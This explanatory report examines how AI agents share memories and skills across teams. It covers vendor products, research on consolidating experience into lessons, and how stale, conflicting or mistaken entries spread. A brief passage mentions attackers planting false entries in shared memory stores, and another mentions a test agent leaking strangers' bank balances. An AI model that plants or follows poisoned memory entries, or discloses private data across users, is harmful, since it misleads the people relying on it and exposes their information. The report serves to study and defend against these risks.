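In an invented case at the billing company, Ana, who works in the refunds team, sees her agent approve a €700 refund by itself. She tells it that the limit for refunds without a manager's approval fell from €1,000 to €500 last week. Every agent her team uses needs the new limit, but in most current products, her colleagues' agents get it only if somebody publishes it or has already set up a shared store.

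### Skills for a whole company

Anthropic introduced organization-wide skills in December 2025. According to its launch post, *Skills per organizzazioni, partner, l'ecosistema*, an administrator uploads a skill once and it is on by default for all employees, who can each switch it off.

Employees have since gained ways to pass on skills of their own. Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* gives the rules as of late November 2026:

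- Owners, the people who administer the company's account, can add a skill for everyone. On Enterprise plans, they can limit it to a group.
- Employees can share a skill with particular colleagues, or with a group if an administrator allows it. Recipients can't edit the skill, and it stays off until they turn it on.
- Employees can publish a skill to the company's library. Depending on a setting, it goes straight in or waits for an owner's approval. Owners can also turn publishing off.

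Open publishing is the default for smaller companies on the Team plan and for Enterprise customers that use Anthropic's automatic security scan, which is on by default where it is available. Other Enterprise customers start with review. In many companies, therefore, no person has to check a skill before colleagues can install it. The scan looks for malicious content, so it would not catch a wrong refund limit in a skill.

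Suppose the refunds team uses a published skill that still contains the €1,000 limit. Ana's remark to her agent doesn't change that skill. If she wrote it, she can edit her copy and publish it again. If the company requires review, the reviewer sees the changes, and colleagues keep the old limit until the reviewer approves them. After that, everyone who uses the skill gets the update automatically.

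Ana has a harder time changing the skill if a colleague wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude*, employees can't publish skills that they installed from the library or that someone shared with them. She can either persuade the author or an owner to make the change, or write a competing skill, which a reviewer might see flagged as a possible duplicate. With open publishing there is no reviewer, and the library could end up with a separate skill for each limit.

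The software adds little delay. Claude Code, for example, checks for changed skills when a session starts and about every ten minutes after that. Most of the delay is the time people take to realize that a skill contains the old limit and then find the person who can change it.

Owners can look up the version history of a published skill. The audit log records who shared a skill with whom, but not what the skill contained.

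### Memory stores and "dreaming"

A correction made in passing fits better in a memory store that agents update themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic added such stores to Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents that other companies build. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, each memory is a file that the agent can edit like any other.

The developers decide which agents can read a store and which can also write to it. In Anthropic's example, an organization-wide store is read-only, while each user has a store that the agent can change, so Ana's new limit is saved only in her own store. If the developers had given the refunds team a shared store with write access, her colleagues' agents could read the new limit the next time they opened the file. But one agent's mistake would spread just as easily, which is a good reason to make the most widely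 shared store read-only.

Several agents can write to one store at the same time without overwriting one another, but this doesn't resolve contradictions between their notes. A log records which agent and session each memory came from. Developers can restore an earlier version of a memory and delete text from its history, for example if an agent saved a customer's card number.

In May 2026, Anthropic released "dreaming" as a research preview. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and reorganizes the memories. The patterns include recurring mistakes, workflows that agents converge on, and preferences that a team shares. Developers choose whether the changes take effect automatically or wait for a person's review. Dreaming is a form of consolidation, the repeated rewriting of stored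 experience into fewer, more general lessons.

Dreaming could carry the new refund limit to the rest of the team. The pattern should be easy to find if five people have corrected their agents about it, but if only Ana has, her correction may look like a personal preference or an exception for one customer. Even if dreaming picks it up, the team won't get it until the next scheduled run, so dreaming suits recurring problems better than a single urgent correction.

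Because dreaming goes back to past sessions, it might avoid some of the loss in Liu's chains of handoff notes. However, agreement among agents isn't strong evidence that a workflow is good. Instances of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they may all converge on the same error.

Anthropic reports that in tests run by Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, agents' completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming. The agents had remembered things like workarounds for particular file types. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so the agents must have completed at most about 17% of the tasks before. The rise could have been from 15% to 90%, or from 2% to 12%. Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate or the number of tasks, or say whether the comparison was with agents that had ordinary memory or none.

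The online retailer Rakuten, another customer, reports that the memory stores cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%, costs by 27% and response times by 34%. Wisedocs, which uses agents to verify documents, reports a 30% gain in speed. Large gains are plausible where agents repeat similar tasks, because remembering one mistake can prevent many others. But these figures come from a product announcement, which is unlikely to include customers with disappointing results. The gains in the SkillClaw experiment, which also reviewed several users' sessions overnight, were far smaller.

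### One agent for the whole team

A team using OpenAI's workspace agents may not need to transfer corrections between agents, because the whole team uses the same one. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), a team builds an agent once and then works with it in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's accountants, for example, share an agent that prepares parts of their month-end close. The company released these agents as a research preview in April 2026 and has since made them generally available on its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans.

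Each agent has its own files, tools and memory, and people can correct it in conversation. OpenAI writes that the agents get better as teams use them, which implies that if one employee corrects the refund agent's limit, her colleagues should get the new limit without doing anything. OpenAI doesn't specify in the announcement whether every user's correction goes into a memory that all users share, or what happens if one user gives the limit as €500 and another as €1,000. If every correction is shared, an employee who misremembers a rule can mislead the whole team.

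Teams can also duplicate an agent for a new workflow. The duplicate is a separate agent, so a later correction to the original probably won't reach it. A company with forty duplicates of its refund agent might have to correct a wrong refund limit in each one.

Administrators control who can use, build and share agents, and can suspend an agent. They can also see each agent's configuration, updates and runs through OpenAI's Compliance API, an interface for oversight software.

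### Personal memory at Google

Google's Gemini Enterprise keeps a separate memory for each user. The memory draws on the user's chats with Gemini and on connected mail, calendars and documents. Users can also save a fact by telling Gemini to remember it. Memory is on by default, but administrators can turn it off for everyone.

Reynar (2026), in *Google's company memory is personal*, argues that this puts team knowledge in the wrong place. He quotes an example from Google's documentation, where a user asks Gemini to remember that a certain colleague should review all new proposals for a project. The rule applies to everyone who writes a proposal, but it is stored in one person's memory. Reynar has a commercial interest in the criticism because his company, this+that, is building a competing product.

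Ana's correction would never reach her colleagues through Memory, but they could find the new limit through Workspace Intelligence or Gemini Enterprise Projects. Workspace Intelligence searches the organization's mail, chats and files, and might return the message that announced the €500 limit. It might also return an older message about the €1,000 limit, with nothing to show which one applies. Projects are shared collections of files and notes. All members of a project can use the new limit if Ana remembers to add it.

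Personal memory also makes a correction harder to complete, because each colleague whose memory contains the old limit has to remove it separately.

### Salesforce's collective memory

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, announced Agent Memory on December 3, 2026. Its purpose is closer to Hinton's claim, because information one agent receives can help agents that do other jobs. Dotson reports an example in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (2026). A customer tells a sales agent about plans to expand into Europe, and a marketing agent could then use this to plan a campaign. Agent Memory captures such information from conversations among agents, employees and customers. The company's databases already hold the rest of the business information its agents use.

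Salesforce engineers Bhonsle, Abraham and Govindarajan described an earlier version of the design in February 2026, in *How Agentic Memory Enables Durable, Reliable AI Agents*. They write that the system extracts possible memories from agents' conversations, human support staff's chats and documents. For each one, it adds an entry, updates or deletes an existing one, or does nothing. Each entry has a source, a time and a confidence score. Official company records take priority over casual remarks in conversation.

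If Agent Memory works the same way and the official refund policy still gives the limit as €1,000, the policy may override Ana's correction even though the correction is right. The same rule protects the company when an employee is mistaken, so how well it works depends on how quickly the company updates its documents. The February design also attached long-term memories to an individual's profile, which suits a customer's plans better than a rule about refunds.

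Agent Memory is part of a broader effort to let agents from different vendors share context within their permissions. Salesforce plans to start releasing the new parts of this system early in its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in February 2027.

### The debate over Tencent's Team Memory

Tencent released Team Memory in August 2026 as part of an open-source project that companies can run on their own computers. It works with several vendors' agents, including Claude Code. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, describes four kinds of shared item:

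- Chat Memory keeps facts, decisions and preferences from conversations.
- Skills record procedures from completed work.
- An LLM-Wiki turns documents into linked pages.
- A Code-Graph maps how the parts of a program depend on one another, so an agent can see what a change might affect.

Every item has one of four visibility levels. Private items are open only to their owner, and team items are open to the whole team. Restricted items are open to particular users, roles or agents, and the fourth level assigns an item to a single agent. New items are private by default. According to a MarkTechPost article that gmagazine republished, even a team's administrators cannot read private items. The system applies these permissions before it searches, so an agent's results never include items it isn't allowed to read.

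Ana's correction would therefore stay in a private Chat Memory until she shared it. Skills can also be reviewed before teammates and their agents get them, as happens with one developer's troubleshooting skill in an example from Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026).

Criticism began within hours of the launch. Kerner found that Tencent's documentation covered who owned each item, who could read it and which version was current. But it contained no process for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents had already used, or for resolving contradictions between two agents' memories. Kerner quotes several practitioners, including Blake Murphy, who pointed out that a wrong fact now spreads to every teammate's agent. Austin Green asked which memory should take precedence when two agents have written contradictory facts about the same software.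 Green also argued that shared memory goes wrong faster than one agent's memory, because an outdated entry reaches people who never saw the session it came from. Virgil Maro was more concerned about who decides what agents should never write down.

Tencent's controls help correct errors because each item has a version and a usage history, so an owner could replace a wrong entry and look up where agents had used it. But somebody has to notice the error first, and replacing the entry doesn't reverse refunds that agents approved under the old limit. A colleague's agent may also have copied the old limit into its private memory, where administrators can't find it.

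Kerner notes that the problem isn't unique to Tencent. Anthropic's developers can restore an earlier version of a memory, but this doesn't undo what agents did based on the wrong version. GitHub's Copilot reduces the risk by having agents check a memory against the current code before they rely on it.

Tencent also reports that adding a long-term user profile raised accuracy from 48% to 76% on PersonaMem, which tests whether an agent correctly applies what it knows about a user. MarkTechPost noted in August that nobody had published an independent reproduction. The test measures how well an agent remembers one person, so it provides no evidence that a team benefits from sharing memories.

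### How the products compare

| Product | Who has access by default | Permission levels | Logs and versions | Does Ana's correction reach colleagues' agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's organization-wide skills | Everyone, if an owner adds the skill; only the author, if an employee creates it | Particular people, a group or everyone | Version history; log of who shared with whom, without contents | Only when the skill's author or an owner updates it, and after review if the company requires it |
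| Anthropic's memory stores | The developers decide | Read-only or read and write, for each store | Log of the agent and session behind each change; earlier versions; deletion from history | Automatically, if they share a writable store; otherwise perhaps later through dreaming, with or without review |
| OpenAI's workspace agents | People with whom the team shares the agent | Administrators control use, building and sharing | Record of configuration, updates and runs | Apparently automatically, if they use the same agent |
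| Google's Gemini Enterprise Memory | One user | Personal only; administrators can turn it off | The user can ask Gemini to forget an entry | Never through Memory |
| Salesforce's Agent Memory | Agents with the necessary permissions | Administrators and users can limit each agent's access | Source, time and confidence score for each entry, in the February design | Possibly automatically, if the system accepts it |
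| Tencent's Team Memory | Only the owner | Private, team, restricted or one agent | Owner, source, version, status and usage of each item | Only after Ana shares it |

### Why companies restrict sharing on purpose

A company could remove many of these barriers by giving every agent access to one store, but privacy is the most obvious reason not to. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI system called Muse gave strangers' bank balances during a chat about fishing. Whatever caused that leak, a shared store creates another way for one to happen, because an agent that can read other customers' information can also repeat it. Bhonsle and colleagues warn that private details from one session can persist into later ones if a system mixes short-term context with long-term memory. Such risks help explain why Anthropic turns skills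 and skill sharing off by default for organizations that must comply with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

Confidentiality also matters between colleagues. If a law firm has two teams advising rival bidders for the same business, neither team's agents should learn what the other team knows. Rewriting experience into a lesson doesn't necessarily make it safe to share. The lesson "Ask this client to pay in advance" contains no financial data, but anyone who reads it can guess that the client is short of money.

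Combining many people's sessions makes it harder to work out who may read the result. Suppose a process like dreaming draws a lesson from three sessions, each of which half the staff may read. If the lesson could reveal something from any of them, only people with access to all three should see it. That is an eighth of the staff (½ × ½ × ½) if the permissions are independent. The more sources a lesson draws on, the fewer people can safely read it, unless someone checks that the confidential details have been removed.

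Job roles limit what agents may do as well as what they may read. Salesforce's Agent Identity, announced together with Agent Memory, lets an employee allow an agent to read account details and draft an email but not send it. Such an agent has little use for lessons about when to send emails.

Some knowledge is also correct for one role and wrong for another. In Wu and colleagues' coding teams, shared procedures may have hurt performance because the agents had different jobs. Ana's correction could cause the same problem. The €500 limit applies to her team, but a manager's agent may be allowed to approve refunds of up to €5,000. If that agent received the new limit as a general rule, the agent would start refusing refunds it should approve.

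## Turning raw experience into written lessons

The first billing agent's trajectory includes forty minutes of failed tests along with its discovery of the ledger database, but the next agent could learn all it needs from one sentence. Writing such a lesson saves reading and can also make the experience useful in different situations. A record of an agent buying cat food is little help with an order for printer paper until someone separates the steps that apply to any purchase from those that don't.

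### Four ways to write lessons

In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads the trajectories of web-browsing agents, picks out routines that recur within larger tasks, and replaces their details with placeholders. The resulting routines are called workflows. For example, the model takes a request to buy dry cat food on Amazon, keeps the routine for finding a product, and writes "{product-name}" in place of "dry cat food". When there are no worked examples to learn from, a second model judges each run, and workflows are drawn only from the runs it judges successful. New workflows can build on old ones. On a map website, the agent first learned to find a place by its name, then used those steps to begin a workflow for looking up a place's zip code.

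In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) keep all the lessons in one document. In the basic version, a model answers a question with the document in its context window and then rewrites the document:

yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th question, yᵢ is the answer, and Mᵢ is the memory at that point. Gen and Cur are the same model with different instructions. Cur isn't given the correct answers, so it has to select what to keep without them. It rewrites the memory after each question, and anything it leaves out is lost. If each rewrite independently had a 99% chance of preserving a detail, the detail would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 questions.

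Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, saw a much more sudden loss when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. By step 60 the document had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

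Their own system, ACE, prevents this by keeping lessons as separate entries in a list. A model attempts the task, a second call to the same model draws lessons from the trajectory, and a third turns those lessons into small additions or changes. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, so no model rewrites the whole list. Each entry also has counters for how often agents found it helpful or harmful.

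*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also learns from failures. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes several items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the reasoning to reuse. Items from failed runs serve as warnings. The system simply adds new items to the store, and later agents search it for items relevant to their task.

### What the lessons add

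| Method | Change to the store | Benchmark and model | No memory | With lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | Adds workflows | WebArena, GPT-4 | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Rewrites the document | AIME 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 50% |
| ACE | Adds or changes entries | AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4% | 59.5% |
| ReasoningBank | Adds items | WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |

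These are large gains for agents whose weights never change, though some are harder to interpret than they look. The 23.5% in the first row comes from an agent that received more information about each web page than Wang and colleagues' agent did. An agent that received the same information as theirs, but no workflows, scored 15.0%, so the workflows may have added about 20 points. The benefit nearly disappeared with newer models. When Ouyang and colleagues tested Agent Workflow Memory on most of the same benchmark, it raised the score by 3.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lowered it by 0.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

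ReasoningBank raised the scores of those three models by 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0% to 57.4%. A rival system that stored whole trajectories never gained more than 1.6 points in these tests. On shopping tasks, ReasoningBank scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% when it learned from failures too. However, Zhao and colleagues' experiments with damaged entries suggest that not all of ReasoningBank's benefit comes from the lessons' content.

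The largest gain is on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the solver has to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of these puzzles on its own and 99% with a version of Dynamic Cheatsheet that also retrieves past answers. Early on, it wrote a short program that tries every combination, and then reused it for the remaining puzzles. With the same instructions but an empty memory, it solved only 19%.

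Like the ledger line, the program is a discovery that fits in a few lines and helps every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never settled on such a program. It kept doing the arithmetic by hand, and its score rose only from 12% to 14%. Suzgun and colleagues found that smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini gained little because they produced too few correct solutions to store.

Good lessons also depend on knowing which attempts worked. ACE raised the average score on two financial benchmarks from 69.1% to 81.9% when the model that wrote the lessons could see the correct answers, and to 77.1% when it couldn't. On one of them, labeling terms in financial reports, ACE lowered the score from 70.7% to 67.3% when it learned during the test without correct answers. AppWorld's agents have an advantage because they can see whether their code runs. An agent fixing billing software can get similar feedback from tests,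 but an agent drafting letters to customers may never learn whether a letter was good.

### One pass or many updates

A store that thousands of agents write to would need constant updating. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to lessons as updates accumulate.

The main test uses puzzles made of colored grids. The solver sees pairs of grids and has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. One rule selects certain objects, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, and another changes them, for example by recoloring them.

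GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles, all of those in the test, with no memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to the same 19 puzzles. When it wrote the lessons in one pass over all the solutions, it could still solve at least 18 of the 19 after ten rounds. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10, or about 53%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results show that this is roughly the success rate.)

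The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage, since the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model happened to get right. In ten repeats, the average was 70.0% with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with streamed ones, so the one-pass memory wasn't as safe as it first looked. The researchers also ran a wider set of 33 puzzles ten times:

| Memory | Average solved per run | Solved at least once in ten runs |
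|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one round, the average had hardly changed, but the memory had left the agent unable to solve a third of the puzzles. To reach that average, it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time, so the memory had also made it more reliable on some puzzles. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the failures, because the researchers had selected puzzles that the agent solved at least half the time without memory. At that rate, the chance of failing a puzzle ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand.

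Written lessons depend on the order and grouping of the updates, unlike averaged gradients, which are the same in whatever order the copies report. On ALFWorld's household tasks, lessons from streamed updates scored 17 to 38 points lower than lessons from a single pass over the same trajectories.

### The rise and fall of accuracy

Performance often improves before it declines. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the score peaked after about 20 updates and then fell until the test ended at 100, sometimes dropping below the no-memory baseline. On WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with workflows drawn from 8 examples, but only 20% of the time with workflows drawn from 128, the same rate as with no memory.

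A good memory at the start didn't prevent the decline. In another ALFWorld experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from 768 successful runs. With these lessons, Qwen3.5-27B solved 41 of 48 tasks, up from 19 without them. After GPT-5-nano rewrote the memory 200 times, Qwen solved only 22. GPT-5-nano is a much weaker model, and a stronger one might have done less harm.

Stronger models also had this problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave four models full control over their own memory, including the ability to inspect, revise and delete entries, and tested each model on 50 grid puzzles as it updated its memory.

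| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The peak is the best of several noisy measurements, so we should expect some decline after it. GPT-5.5 fell only six puzzles from its peak and Claude Sonnet 5 only five. Claude also finished ahead of its no-memory baseline. The other two models each fell eleven puzzles, which is harder to explain by chance.

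The length of the memory doesn't explain these declines. Padding the prompt with thousands of irrelevant puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

### Which part of an update does the damage

The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a stream of 400 solved puzzles and had it update its memory after each one. They varied the restrictions on what the model could see or change during an update, then tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families.

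| What each update could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| No lessons: the agent kept the solved puzzles | 76.6% |

With no memory, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6%. All three versions that banned rewriting scored higher than the one that allowed it, and keeping the solved puzzles themselves worked best.

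Banning rewriting alone raised the score by 6.8 points, about as much as the rewriting condition's score varied from run to run. Also hiding the earlier lessons raised it by another 20. These results don't quite support the paper's claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. A model that can see an earlier mistake may fit new evidence to it, even if it can't edit the old entry. Deletion seems to have helped for the same reason, by removing some of the mistakes.

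Hiding the old lessons from the model is impractical because it then can't avoid writing duplicates. With eight puzzles per update, the store became nearly five times as large and eventually overflowed the context window. Hiding the lessons also showed no clear benefit at that batch size.

The gap between 70.0% and 76.6% probably arises when the model first writes a solution up as a lesson and leaves something out. Liu found a similar pattern in chains of handoff notes, where compressing the full record once lost less than writing each note from the previous one.

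### How lessons go wrong

Wrong grouping occurs when a model draws one lesson from experiences that don't belong together. When the model had to consolidate after every eight puzzles, it often merged solutions from different families. In one run, only one lesson remained after ten passes through the 19 puzzles. The lesson was to find a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. On a puzzle that only required erasing every object of one color, the solver followed this lesson and produced an empty grid. Without memory, the same model solved the puzzle with a program of a few lines.

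This example also suggests that the 19-puzzle test may have been harsher than ordinary use. The paper reproduces a version of the solver's instructions that requires it to choose a stored strategy, and the only one available is this lesson about frames, which an ordinary agent could have ignored. When the researchers optimized the instructions, the solver's accuracy with a damaged memory rose from 47.9% to 66.3%, and the best instructions told it to treat the memory as a tentative hint. Still, the one-pass and streamed conditions used the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference between those conditions.

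A correct lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. Early in the ALFWorld run, the memory included a note that cooling or cleaning an object is simpler than heating it, because the agent can usually do it while holding the object. After 200 updates, no entry contained this distinction. By then, advice about using a desk lamp had become an instruction to light every target, which appeared in 21 of 38 entries even though only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. Ana's correction about refunds could lose its condition too if an update shortened "the limit is €500 for the refunds team" to "the limit is €500".

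Sometimes many conditions disappear at once. In a similar run, a single update merged 50 entries into one general procedure. Qwen3.5-27B then solved 24 of 48 tasks, down from 37 but still more than the 19 it solved without memory.

Leaving out a condition can make an entry harmful. One of eight WebShop workflows, all written only from perfect runs, directed the agent to keep turning pages until it found a suitable product, without defining "suitable" or when to stop. Deleting that workflow raised GPT-5.4-mini's successes from 7 to 14 out of 50 and cut its page turns from 421 to 181. GPT-5-mini's successes rose from 18 to 23. Each result comes from a single run, but both models also turned far fewer pages.

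A useful lesson can lose its specific advice through rewriting even if it has many votes. In ExpeL, another system that Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested, the top entry had 99 votes. It began as specific advice on examining one object with another and ended up as general advice to prioritize actions that advance the agent's current goal. Most of the votes were for earlier versions of the text.

Overfitting is the opposite problem, where a lesson keeps irrelevant details. When the researchers repeatedly gave the model puzzles from a single family, it could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. In ALFWorld, ACE wrote that an agent with a hot mug should put it straight into the cabinet. That worked in the original task, but other tasks of the same kind end at a countertop or a shelf. Adding examples to the store doesn't help if they all come from one narrow kind of work.

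### Lessons compared with the records behind them

If consolidation loses so much information, an agent might do better with the records themselves. The figures below show the agent's success rate, in percent, when it had either all the records or the lessons each method produced from them.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | Records | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
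| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 51.6 | 91.1 | 75.3 | 69.1 | 57.1 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 50.5 | 81.9 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 68 | 64 |

The records did much better than the alternatives in ALFWorld. The differences were smaller in AppWorld, where ACE did best with Claude Haiku 4.5. A model had already summarized each run, so these records were not completely raw. The ALFWorld result is therefore evidence against merging many runs into shared lessons, but not against shortening a single run.

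It also seems to conflict with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that lessons beat stored trajectories on WebArena. Differences between the tasks may explain this. ALFWorld has six types of household task, so a record of heating one mug is nearly a solution for heating another. WebArena's tasks have less in common, and its unsummarized trajectories contain more irrelevant material.

It is hard to tell from the study how fast lessons would deteriorate in a company's store, because the grid puzzles came from only six families and agents had every lesson in context instead of searching for the relevant ones. Many of the lessons also came from correct solutions or successful runs. In a deployed store, agents misled by a bad lesson would also produce the trajectories for the next update, so lessons could deteriorate faster.

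However, even the worst condition in the test of 400 updates scored 43.2%, compared with 38.6% without memory, and ACE's lessons clearly helped in ALFWorld. Updating less often also helped. GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 puzzles was 59.0% when it consolidated 32 puzzles at a time instead of one. This favors scheduled reviews, like Anthropic's dreaming, over an update after every session.

Agents that could keep, delete or consolidate records mostly kept them. The paper's abstract reports that this doubled their accuracy compared with forced consolidation. But in a table of ten repeated runs, the two modes never differ by more than 8 points and forced consolidation is sometimes ahead, so it is unclear how much agents gain from being free to choose.

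Agents can't keep every record in context for long either, because the records of many copies soon outgrow any context window. An organization can store the records elsewhere and use them to rebuild a faulty lesson, but its agents then have to search them or go back to relying on lessons.

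## How stale, contradictory and mistaken entries spread

Repeated rewriting can spoil a good lesson, but an entry that has never been edited can also mislead agents.

### Three kinds of bad entry

Some entries are wrong from the start. Suppose the first billing agent happens to wait two minutes after starting the ledger database and notes that agents must do so, although the wait made no difference. Every later agent that follows the note wastes two minutes and has no reason to doubt the note, because the tests pass every time.

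Other entries were once correct but have gone out of date. The €1,000 refund limit, for example, was correct until the week before Ana's agent used it. A real case came to light in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping website. Amazon said that in one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blames the extent of the damage on systems that let one team's error spread too far, not on AI. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that this reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon, however, maintains that only one incident involved AI tools.

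Two entries can also conflict when neither is false. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions about hospital records. One user explains that by "last year" they mean the past 12 months, and the agent stores this. When another user asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent silently applies the first user's definition and gives a wrong answer.

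These entries need different safeguards. A test before saving could catch the two-minute wait, because a run without the wait would also succeed. No test could have caught the €1,000 limit on the day someone saved it. The definition of "last year" is valid but lacks a note saying whose definition it is.

### What changes when many people share a store

Here is an example with invented figures. A shared store serves 500 runs a day. In 4% of them the agent retrieves a wrong entry, and in 60% of those cases it follows the entry:

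500 × 0.04 × 0.60 = 12 affected runs a day, or 360 in 30 days

A single user with a private store, 5 runs a day and the same error rates would have about 4 affected runs in that time (5 × 0.04 × 0.60 × 30 = 3.6).

The risk to any one run is 2.4% in both cases. Sharing changes how many runs a mistake can affect before somebody corrects it, partly in the shared store's favor. Suppose a single entry causes all the failures, and each affected run has a 2% chance of leading someone to notice and fix it. On average, 50 runs then go wrong before the fix, whoever owns the store. The shared store reaches that number in about four days, while the single user takes more than a year. If a hundred people each had the same mistake in a private store, each would have to discover it separately, after about 5,000 bad runs in total.

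However, the chance of noticing is probably lower in a shared store. People who never saw the session that produced an entry are less likely to recognize it as wrong, and those who recognize the mistake may lack permission to change the entry, as Ana would with a colleague's skill. If the chance of noticing falls from 2% to 0.2%, the average rises to 500 bad runs. This is one reason Margalit and colleagues argue that shared memory needs controls on scope, timing and origin that a single agent's memory mostly doesn't need.

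Yang and colleagues tested how easily one user's harmless convention affects another user's results in two systems running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent writes code to query hospital databases and keeps its past answers as examples for later questions. MURMUR keeps one continuing conversation that several users of a Slack workspace share. The researchers had one user state a convention, such as rounding costs to the nearest whole number, and then ran related tasks for other users. They chose only tasks that the agent had solved without the convention in its memory.

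In these tests, GPT-4o usually applied a rule from the store without regard to whose rule it was. The convention changed the later user's result in 60% and 71% of runs on the two hospital databases and in 57% of runs in the workspace. These figures don't measure how often the problem would occur in ordinary work, because the researchers picked tasks that the convention could affect.

Removing personal conventions before saving helped most when the store held only conversation. It reduced the rate from 57% to 6% in the workspace, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital databases. EHRAgent's entries include program code, and a rounding rule can remain in the code after the sentence explaining it is removed.

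Attackers can also plant false entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how these entries spread between agents through shared stores.

### Agents copy the examples they retrieve

The 12 affected runs a day in the example above are only the direct effect. If the system saves each of those runs as an example for later agents, the store gains 360 flawed examples in a month.

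*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an early study of this problem, tested three agents running on GPT-4o-mini: EHRAgent, a driving agent that plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and an agent that identifies types of network attack. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, retrieving one to four similar examples for each task. The researchers varied which of each agent's own runs were added to its memory.

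| Runs added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those that passed an automatic check by a language model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those close to the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents performed worse when they saved everything than when they added nothing to memory. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience-following". The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, good or bad. They saw the same pattern when the driving agent ran on the stronger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

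To measure the effect of copied errors, the researchers repeated the driving experiment with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately. When the memory accepted every run, or all those approved by the automatic check, the gap between the two versions widened over time, which is consistent with new runs copying old errors and then being stored themselves. With the strictest selection, the gap gradually closed.

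Even a crude check, saving only the runs where EHRAgent itself had signaled that the task was complete, more than doubled its accuracy compared with saving everything. But the best results in every column depend on knowing the correct answers. Copying doesn't always do much damage, since bad examples hardly affected the network-attack agent.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting any entry that agents had retrieved at least five times if the resulting runs scored badly on average. The table shows the results of adding this rule to the two selective methods.

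| How the system judged runs | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check, no deletion | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Automatic check, with deletion | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Correct answers, no deletion | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
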